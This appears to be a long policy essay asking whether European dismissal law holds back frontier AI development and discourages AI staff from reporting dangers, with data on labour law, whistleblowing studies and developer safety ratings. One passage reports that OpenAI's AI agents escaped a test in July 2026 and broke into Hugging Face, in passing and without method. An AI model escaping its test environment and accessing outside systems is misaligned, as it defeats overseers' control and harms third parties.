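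Most studies of the 2008 law's effect on innovation find that it helped. Xiaoran Ni and Yujie Zhu compared labour-intensive listed Chinese firms with other listed firms and found that the labour-intensive ones innovated more after the law took effect. Lijing Tong and colleagues reached a similar result. One explanation is that costlier labour gives firms a reason to automate, as Bena and colleagues argued was the case in American states.

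These results are weak evidence about frontier AI. The law took effect in the year of the financial crisis, when China also began to tax certified high-tech firms at 15% instead of 25%. Owning patents or similar rights helped a firm qualify, and local governments paid for patent applications, so a rise in Chinese patents does not necessarily mean a rise in invention.

China reached the frontier despite having strict dismissal law on the books, so such law does not always prevent a country from getting there. China is weaker evidence against the claim that high dismissal costs hold countries back, because dismissing the people who build AI there is probably cheap. The law also cannot explain China's recent rise, because it stayed the same while China's output of notable models doubled from its 2024 total of 15.

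### Britain and Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, when it had about 75 employees and no product. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, more than the reported purchase price, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. In 2023 Google merged it with its AI laboratory Google Brain. Hassabis runs the combined company, Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, from London.

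Dismissal law was not much of an obstacle for a company like DeepMind. Employees in Britain needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, so a young laboratory could dismiss most of its staff almost as easily as an American one could. But DeepMind lacked an owner in Britain that could absorb its large losses for years.

Whether Britain has a frontier developer depends on how one counts. Stanford's index lists Google DeepMind's models under Google and gives Britain a single notable model. Epoch AI stated that every leading model was American, but the data behind that statement list Google DeepMind's models under both Britain and the United States. In those data, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the end of 2025, with 154.0 against 152.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A London-based laboratory therefore helped to build the highest-scoring model, and restructuring costs in Britain are two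 and a half times the American average.

DeepMind's research in London is a problem for any version of the theory in which European labour law prevents radical research in Europe. It is less of a problem for Saint-Paul's version, in which strict rules lower what large European companies will pay for a risky start-up. No European company bought DeepMind, but one sale can't show that dismissal costs were the reason.

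### France and Mistral

France has high restructuring costs and the strongest AI developer in the European Union, Mistral. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded the company in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. Mistral released its first open-weight model later that year.

Mistral trails the frontier, though the size of the gap depends on the test. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had passed that level eight months earlier with o1-mini, which scored 136.6. That lag was close to China's average, although the margin of error on Mistral's score was wide.

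In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. The preview version scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China, but four Chinese companies had open models that scored higher (Downing 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The American leaders scored 53 on what appears to be the same version of the index. After three more weeks of training, Large 4 solved 41% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, up from 28%. That equalled GLM-5.3, one of the two best Chinese open models, but Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9% (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

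Mistral did this with far less computing power than its rivals. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained the model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, in a cluster that draws 10 megawatts. The largest models in Stanford HAI's data, such as Grok 3, needed more than 100 megawatts. Mistral matched one of the best Chinese models on a coding test with a tenth of that power, so it does not seem to lack good researchers or the freedom to use them.

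Paris was a centre of AI research before Mistral existed. Meta opened a laboratory there in 2015, and Lample and Lacroix helped develop LLaMA, the Meta model whose release in February 2023 started much of the open-weight movement. Meta chose to do risky research under French employment law, but it had few research staff there, so closing the laboratory would have cost little next to its other spending.

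Germany also had a potential frontier developer in Aleph Alpha, which Jonas Andrulis founded in Heidelberg in 2019. In 2023 it announced more than $500 million of funding, though part of this was for research and future contracts rather than shares. In 2024 it stopped competing to build large general models and turned to helping companies and governments use AI. Andrulis complained that having a European language model was not enough of a business, rather than that he could not dismiss staff.

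### Small countries where layoffs are cheap

Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland should do well if restructuring costs are decisive. Each has part of what a frontier developer would need, but none has a frontier developer of its own.

Switzerland has more AI researchers and developers per person than any country except perhaps Singapore. Many of them work for American companies, including Google, which employs about 5,000 people in Zurich. Two federal universities and a national computing centre developed the best-known Swiss language model, Apertus, and released it in 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Mistral's Large 4. They designed Apertus to be open and multilingual rather than to lead benchmarks.

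Sweden's Lovable, a fast-growing company whose product writes software for people who cannot program, relies on models from other developers. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, which the Novo Nordisk Foundation largely paid for, opened in 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia chips, fewer than half as many as Mistral used for one model.

These absences are weaker evidence against the theory than they look, because the three countries together have only about 26 million people. Five American companies build models at or near the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI), or one for every 68 million Americans. At the same rate per person, the three countries would be expected to have 0.4 such companies, with about a two-in-three chance of having none.

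The same calculation for the European Union, with 450 million people, gives between six and seven companies. The EU has none at the frontier, though Mistral comes closest. Chance can't explain that, so something else about Europe must. But differences within Europe don't suggest that the explanation is dismissal cost. Among the nine European countries Coatanlem and Coste studied, the two with a notable model in 2025 have the fourth and seventh lowest dismissal costs. The link they found between cheap layoffs and R&D spending does not extend to AI models, probably because Danish and Swiss R&D is largely drug development.

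### South Korea

South Korea produced more notable models in 2025 than all of Europe, and two thirds as many per person as the United States. Its labour law allows economic layoffs only in cases of urgent necessity and requires employers to give staff representatives 50 days' notice.

LG, one of South Korea's large family-controlled groups, built four of the five. Such groups own companies in many industries and can move people between them, as Saint-Paul noted of Japan. The government also chose five teams in 2025, including LG's, to build national models with state support. Korean models are well short of the frontier, so the case shows that a country with strict rules can build large models, but not that it can lead.

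### Rival explanations

Supporters and critics of the job-protection theory agree that Europe is behind. They disagree about which cause matters most, and the causes are hard to separate because several of them could have caused one another.

Capital is the most obvious alternative explanation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023. The largest comparable European investment was the €1.3 billion that the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML put into Mistral in 2025. Yet China reached second place with less than a twentieth of America's private investment. That figure understates Chinese spending because large companies there pay for AI from their own profits. Alibaba alone promised ¥380 billion (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Big technology companies provided much of the money in both countries, and Europe has few such companies.

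Investors and the Chinese state have funded China's six leading AI companies even though, according to Epoch AI, these companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This fits poorly with Coatanlem and Coste's reply that capital is scarce because returns are low.

Countries' computing power closely matches their ranking in frontier AI development. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. American export controls are a large part of the reason, and Huawei's chips don't make up the difference. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

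Computing power can't be the whole answer for Europe, however. China has about twice Europe's share of computing power but produced 15 times as many notable models. Companies buy chips they expect to use profitably, so Europe's shortage of chips also partly reflects a shortage of companies that want them.

Energy is a weaker explanation. Mario Draghi's report found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. But Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing frontier models, so tripling its price would add 4–12% to that cost. How quickly companies can connect large data centres to the grid matters more than the price of electricity. Most of Europe's AI capacity is now in the Nordic countries, which have cheap power and, in Denmark and Sweden, cheap layoffs. These conditions have attracted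 data centres but no frontier developer.

Europe has more consumers than the United States, so market size would favour it if companies could reach them all as easily. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries act like a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. It inferred these figures from how much less European countries trade with each other than a model predicts, so they reflect differences in language and taste as well as rules. Fragmentation probably hurts a company that sells to banks or hospitals more than one that sells access to a model over the internet. Mistral can sell to a programmer in Texas on the same terms as OpenAI. South Korea is also evidence that a large home market is not necessary, though one does help a company grow large enough to pay for the next model.

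Many of the people who built American AI were immigrants. Six of the eight people who wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, were born outside the United States. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. American companies still lead, but a fall this recent would take years to show in their models. Migration could explain why the lead arose even if it is not needed to keep it.

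Universities explain less of the national differences than they might seem to, because large models no longer come from university research. In 2025 industry produced 87 notable models and universities produced one. The 20 organisations with the most notable models since 2014 include Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Washington, MIT and New York University, but Oxford is the only European institution among them. Switzerland has a high concentration of researchers but no frontier company, which suggests that Europe is better at training people than at employing them in companies that grow large.

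Regulation came too late to explain the American lead. The EU's AI Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, long after that lead was established. The EU's data-protection law dates only from 2018. Coatanlem and Coste show Europe's share of worldwide business R&D in technology falling from 22% to 9% over about 20 years, and much of that period came before either law. Britain has had no equivalent of the AI Act, and it has no independent frontier developer either. Regulation may still affect future AI development.

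### What is left for job protection to explain

The location of frontier developers offers little support for the idea that job protection holds back European AI directly, by raising the cost of running a frontier developer there. Mistral, Meta's Paris laboratory and Google DeepMind all grew in countries with higher restructuring costs than the American average, and the European countries where those costs are lowest have nothing comparable.

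Strict employment protection could also have held back frontier AI indirectly, by keeping Europe from developing technology companies rich enough to fund it. This remains plausible, since such companies paid for most of the leading models in both the United States and China. It also fits the long fall in Europe's share of technology R&D if, as in Bartelsman and colleagues' model, an unchanged law does more damage during a technological upheaval.

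Cette and Lopez estimate that American-style dismissal rules would raise French R&D capital by about half. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, a similar increase in Europe's computing capacity would raise its share of the world total from 5% to about 7.5%, around a tenth of the American share. That would be enough for several developers of Mistral's size, or one much larger one. The effect could be much larger in an industry where the largest companies take most of the profit, but no one has measured it.

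Comparing countries is unlikely to settle the question. Nearly all of the apparent support for the theory comes from the United States, which also has the most capital, chips and large technology companies, and for decades attracted the most foreign researchers. Among the other countries, those where dismissal is easier do not tend to have more capable models.

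## Does job security make AI staff more likely to report dangers?

Job security probably makes people more willing to report dangers at work. The best evidence comes from the United States, where serious accidents became rarer after state courts barred employers from firing staff for reporting hazards or claiming compensation for injuries. But most of the improvement seems to have come in workplaces with a union, and few American AI researchers have one. For well-paid researchers, the terms of their shares and confidentiality agreements probably matter at least as much as the risk of dismissal.

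### What speaking up can cost

An employee who reports a danger often gains nothing from it herself, and she may lose her job. The expected cost to her is

chance that her employer fires her for it × what she would lose

Suppose a factory worker who was fired would lose $25,000 in wages before finding another job and receive $10,000 in unemployment benefits, for a net loss of $15,000. If there is a one-in-three chance that her employer would fire her for reporting a danger, reporting costs her $5,000 on average. A law that cut the chance to one in ten would lower that cost to $1,500. Raising her benefits by $5,000 instead would lower it to about $3,300, without making it harder for the employer to dismiss anyone.

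Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, studied up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. More than a third of the employees' allegations led to a firing, by their own account, and only 21% led to no retaliation at all. Firing is probably less common among everyone who raises a concern, because people whose employers listen have less reason to sue.

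Dey and colleagues also used public records to compare the whistleblowers with similar employees at the same firms. The whistleblowers' income, estimated from the neighbourhoods they lived in, was 7% to 9% lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss, and managers lost little.

Fear of retaliation keeps some people from reporting wrongdoing. *New Study Shines Light on Chilling Effect of Whistleblower Retaliation* (Schweller, 2024) describes a study in which more than 80% of finance professionals who had seen or suspected a crime did not report it. Nearly half of those who stayed silent cited fear of retaliation. The rest presumably had other reasons, which job security would not remove.

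### Accidents fell after courts restricted retaliation

*Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) estimates that the public policy exception to at-will employment explains 14% of the fall in America's rate of fatal workplace injuries between 1979 and 1994. The exception first protected people who served on a jury or refused to lie in court. Court rulings extended it to injury compensation claims in 1973 and to whistleblowing in 1981. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

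Workers had a right to complain about hazards before then, but it was weak. Federal safety law has banned retaliation since 1970, yet an employer who breaks the ban pays no fine. In a 1990 survey, fewer than a tenth of government safety inspectors thought workers could definitely complain without fear.

The 2022 working paper by Johnson and colleagues compares accidents in states that had and had not adopted the exception. Its two measures are the number of inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers, and the number of workplace deaths that states reported to the National Safety Council, a non-profit. On both measures, the accident rate fell by about 12% after a state adopted the exception.

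The 14% figure follows in three steps:

1. The share of American workers in states with the exception rose from 39% in 1980 to 84% in 1994, an increase of 45 percentage points.
2. If deaths fell by 12.4% among that 45%, the national rate fell by 0.45 × 12.4%, or about 5.6%.
3. The actual rate fell by 41%, from 7.5 to 4.4 deaths per 100,000 workers, and 5.6 is about 14% of 41.

Several checks support the result. Accident rates in the adopting states were not diverging from those in other states before the ruling, and they fell within about a year of it. Accidental deaths outside work did not change. So many states adopted the exception that few remained for a clean comparison. Baker and colleagues described this weakness in the standard method, but two newer estimators that correct for it gave similar results.

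It is less clear that more reporting caused the improvement. Johnson and colleagues measure accidents and have no data on how many people spoke up. The exception also protects workers who claim compensation for an injury, and each claim tends to raise the employer's insurance premium, so employers may have made workplaces safer to avoid claims.

State whistleblower statutes are a more direct test, since they protect only reporting. They were associated with about 8% fewer accidents in the simplest comparison, but that estimate changed as Johnson and colleagues added controls, and the data on deaths showed no clear effect. Statutes had a larger effect where employees could win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can far exceed lost pay, so weak protections may do almost nothing.

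In the most detailed comparison, accidents fell by about 23% in unionised workplaces and by about 1% in others. States whose laws weaken unions saw no detectable improvement. Johnson and colleagues think this is because unions tell members about their rights and help them use those rights. Taken at face value, these results mean the same rule might achieve little in a non-union software company.

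This evidence also concerns a narrow rule, the public policy exception, which makes it expensive to fire someone for reporting a hazard but does not raise the cost of closing a failed project. Autor and colleagues found no robust effect of the exception on employment. A country could adopt this rule, which made American workplaces safer, without adopting German severance costs.

### Cheaper dismissal for the worker

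Unemployment benefits reduce what a worker loses if she is fired without changing the employer's right to fire her, so they offer another way to test whether fear of losing a job discourages reporting. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in American benefits. Violations and penalties rose too, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect appeared mainly at firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is most likely.

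More complaints do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, and some of the additional complaints may have come from people who already planned to leave. Still, the result fits the simple model above well. It is also encouraging for Danish-style flexicurity, at least on reporting.

Dahl and Knepper's *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* tests whether fear of losing a job keeps victims quiet. If it does, only those with the most serious cases should come forward when jobs are scarce. They found that the average complaint to the federal regulator did become stronger when unemployment rose, and again after North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits in 2013.

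### From factories to AI laboratories

A worker next to an unguarded saw has a reason to complain because she could lose her own hand, and so do her colleagues. A dangerous AI model would mostly hurt people outside the company, so staff who report it have to take a personal risk on behalf of strangers.

An inspector can check in five minutes whether a saw breaks a written safety rule. But researchers disagree about whether a given AI model is dangerous, and a company may break no law by releasing it. American whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, so they may not protect staff who report such a model.

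AI companies also have no accident rate to measure. Johnson and colleagues could detect a 12% change because thousands of Americans died at work every year. If job security made a catastrophe at an AI company 12% less likely, researchers could not detect the difference. At best, they could measure whether staff report more.

Aviation and nuclear power are closer comparisons in one respect, because their accidents can kill people outside the industry. In the United States, a specific federal law protects nuclear workers from retaliation. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the workplace-safety agency OSHA enforces 25 such laws, including this one, in industries from food to transport. None of the 25 deals specifically with AI.

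Even employees with general job security may not report wrongdoing. Volkswagen's German factory workers had a promise of no layoffs, and German law protected its engineers well. Yet the company rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests for years, until outsiders measured the exhaust on the road. In late 2015 the company promised not to dismiss employees who told it what they knew by the end of November, and about 50 came forward. A ban on layoffs does little to reassure someone who fears punishment for her own part in the wrongdoing, or a stalled career for exposing her boss.

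### OpenAI's exit agreements and dismissals

Most of what the public knows about retaliation at AI companies concerns OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put his stake at nearly $2 million. After the press coverage OpenAI dropped the threat, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

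Dismissal law did not affect Kokotajlo's choice, because he had resigned. A German engineer with complete job security would have faced the same choice if her contract had contained the same clause and a court had upheld it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism of risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after that had failed. They said that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

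Five of the 13 signatories still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used his name. He worked in London, under British law, but one case is not enough to show that the law made the difference.

OpenAI has also dismissed people who say they had raised safety concerns, and each time it has denied that the concerns were the reason. In April 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns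 about children. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. About two months later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

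NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak, the technical contact for the investigation, said the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, and that she had once needed access to it, which the IT department never revoked. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details and called the matter a "breach of trust".

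Outsiders cannot tell who is right, partly because of at-will employment. OpenAI did not need a reason to dismiss the three, so it never has to prove one unless they sue, and their colleagues have to guess why they were dismissed. Wang concluded that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups could be next. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, some of the remaining staff will have concluded the same.

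In Germany, OpenAI would have had to give the three employees written notice, and they could have challenged their dismissal in court. OpenAI would then have had to prove what they did. They might still have lost, since a serious breach of confidentiality is a valid ground for dismissal there, sometimes without notice. But a judge would have examined the evidence, and the remaining staff would have had more than rumour to rely on. This scrutiny is probably the most useful thing that ordinary European job protection could add at an AI company, though it would not help recruits in their first six months.

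### What whistleblower law covers now

Europe's main whistleblowing law, the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act. People can report to their employer or directly to a public authority, but going to the press is protected only in limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an authority fails to act in time. An employer that dismisses someone who has made a report must show that it had another reason. Workers cannot waive these rights by contract.

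The directive is useful to AI staff because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public and to report serious incidents. A researcher who believes her company skipped a risk assessment can therefore report a legal violation. If the company did the assessment properly and released the model anyway, she may have no violation to report. The directive works through the laws of member countries, so it offers little protection to someone employed in San Francisco by a company that sells in Europe.

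Since 1999, British law has protected workers who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. It sets no minimum period of service and no cap on compensation for dismissal. On paper this suits AI dangers better than the EU's law, though the conditions for going public are strict.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Developers may not punish employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or use contracts to prevent such reports. The term roughly means a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell those who use it what they are doing about their reports.

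California's AI law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who trains models and discovers a danger would probably not qualify. The executive who raised concerns about children would also have had trouble, because such harm would rarely meet the law's threshold.

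Other California law may fill part of the gap. Under the state's public policy exception, a dismissed employee can win punitive damages if the firing violated a policy set out in law. Before SB 53, it was hard to name a law that a reckless model release would violate. A court could now treat SB 53 as establishing such a policy. Given what Johnson and colleagues found about weak statutes, this may be worth more than SB 53's own remedies.

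The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law forbids what the company did. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues argued for a stronger version. A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, the draft could remove SB 53's protections before anything replaces them.

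| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive with the AI Act | Staff, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited cases |
| British law | Workers, from their first day | Danger to anyone's health or safety, or lawbreaking | The employer or certain regulators, and others under strict conditions |
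| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| Federal bill (not passed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Substantial danger, breaches of federal law, or security lapses | Federal agencies, Congress or a manager |

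None of these laws clearly protects someone who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR, and Balesni and Korbak say they lost their jobs for doing so. Evaluators are often the only outsiders with the technical knowledge to judge a concern. SB 53 would not have cancelled the clause that OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to sign, except where the clause blocked reports to the recipients in the table. He could still have had to choose between keeping his shares and criticising the company in a newspaper.

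### Resigning and then speaking

The obvious objection is that AI researchers don't need job security to report dangers, because they are rich and rival companies want to hire them, and that they can leave and speak out if they think their employer is dangerous.

Several AI staff have publicly raised safety concerns. Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on the first and largest stage of training models. In September 2026 he resigned in public and left the industry. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In October David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had written the safety reports behind 12 launches. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International,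 2026) reports that he argued in an essay that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

These departures had influence. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites Semafor's reporting that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a safety bill that senators from both parties were negotiating. It is hard to think of an internal report that has had as much effect.

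Staff also speak up without leaving. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slower pace. Nearly all of them were presumably employed at will, but they were not too afraid of their employers to sign.

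But most of these statements were opinions about the industry, and some executives were voicing similar ones. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI were mainly about who had shared which information with whom. An employee who says that superintelligence is dangerous takes a much smaller risk than one who says that a particular test failed and that her manager left it out of the report. Regulators need such specific disclosures more than general warnings, and resigning does not make them safe, because confidentiality agreements continue after the job ends.

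Employees who leave also lose inside knowledge of the next model. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, the members who care most about an organisation's quality tend to go first, so it loses the people most likely to push for improvement. If the researchers most worried about safety resign, those who remain will be less worried on average, which could make a company more dangerous even as the public becomes better informed.

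Nor is leaving as cheap as it looks. Take a researcher who holds $2 million in shares that she will receive only if she stays, and who could find an equally well-paid job after losing about $100,000 in wages. If she resigns to speak out, she loses $2.1 million. A rival might make up for the shares, but not if she leaves the industry, as Coxon did. If she stays and reports, with a one-in-three chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $700,000. Compare two ways to reduce it:

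- A law that cut the chance of dismissal to one in ten would lower her expected loss to $210,000.
- A contract that let dismissed staff keep their shares would lower it to about $33,000, even if the company remained just as likely to fire her.

The numbers are invented, but with these chances of dismissal, the contract helps her more than the law whenever shares make up over 70% of what she would lose. This supports the view that the terms of share awards matter more than dismissal law for senior staff. Unemployment benefits, which increased reporting in Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's study, would not matter to her. California has long capped them at $450 a week, or $11,700 over six months, about three days of average pay at Anthropic.

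Dismissal is a bigger threat to other people who work on AI. A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Contractors who label data or test models for harmful outputs earn far less and hold no shares, yet they may be the first to see a problem. Dey and colleagues found that managers recover from whistleblowing while ordinary employees do not, which suggests that employees lower down in a company cannot leave as easily as famous researchers can.

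Protection against lawsuits may help even people who can easily change jobs. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied state laws that let courts quickly dismiss lawsuits meant to silence critics. It compared workplaces of the same company in different states and found that injuries fell where such a law took effect, and fell more in industries where workers change employers often. The laws also protect journalists and neighbours, so the study cannot show how much of the fall came from employees speaking up. The results still suggest that job mobility and legal protection for speech work better together than either alone. This is relevant to AI researchers who have plenty of job offers but are bound by strict confidentiality agreements.

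Governments could also pay people to report. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that when appeal courts made False Claims Act rewards more attractive, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the quality of the lawsuits did not fall. But the average whistleblower in their related study could expect only about $140,000, far less than $2 million in shares. The reward also comes out of what the government recovers from the company, so there is no reward for reporting a dangerous decision that broke no law.

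## Are European AI developers more careful than American ones?

There is little public evidence that European AI developers are more careful than American ones. Mistral, the only developer based in the European Union that comes close to the frontier, finished last of nine companies in the latest independent safety rating. But the rating depends heavily on what companies publish, and a single company is too small a sample to show whether job protection makes developers more careful. Staff in Europe can influence their employers through works councils and unions, though there is no public case of either changing how a developer tests or releases a model.

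### The latest ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produced the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used public documents, press reports and a questionnaire to the companies. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the domains they knew best, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), with no fixed weights for the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

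The table shows the six companies most relevant here. The last column comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Company | Overall score | Published safety framework | Outside testing before release | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Signed (by Google) |
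| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Not signed |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | None mentioned | Safety chapter only |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | None mentioned | Signed |

Nobody did well, since Anthropic's score is a C+. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D− for sharing information.

A company that keeps quiet will score badly even if it is careful. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the questionnaire. In an AFP story on eNCA, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, the institute's president says his organisation contacted Mistral many times. Mistral replied that the rating did not suit the way it develops models. Mistral also declines to give information about its training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*.

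Two of the indicators partly measure agreement with the institute, namely whether the company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. But both belong to the information-sharing domain, where Mistral got its best grade, so dropping that domain would not improve its overall grade.

An older rating had similar results. In October 2024 the French non-profit SaferAI graded six companies on how they looked for flaws in their models, anticipated threats and reduced risks. xAI came last with 0 out of 5, Mistral and Meta were also rated "very weak", and Anthropic came first (Chow 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*). The two ratings are not fully independent, because the newer one uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety-framework domain.

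### Safety frameworks and testing

A safety framework is a document stating which capabilities a developer considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. None is from the European Union. Nine are American or American-owned, and the others are from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

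At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies signed commitments that included publishing a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral.

It also found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3, the model it assessed. These tests check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. For the same period, it found detailed reports on these tests from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and less detailed ones from xAI.

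Outside testers can find problems that a developer misses or would rather not report. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to the British and American governments' AI institutes and to several private evaluators before release. The longest any outside tester had continuous access was between two and three weeks. The British institute also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and misaligned behaviour.

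American practice still has large gaps. Outside testing of OpenAI's model finished only after the company's staff had been using it widely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, and OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish what they found before release. The institute found no company that had commissioned independent experts to check its safety evaluations. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if a model became too dangerous.

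There are no comparable figures for safety staff. The experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and credited the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba for having dedicated teams. Mistral has not disclosed the size of its team.

### What the EU code commits companies to

The AI Act contains little detail on how developers should meet their duty to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and others must prove compliance another way.

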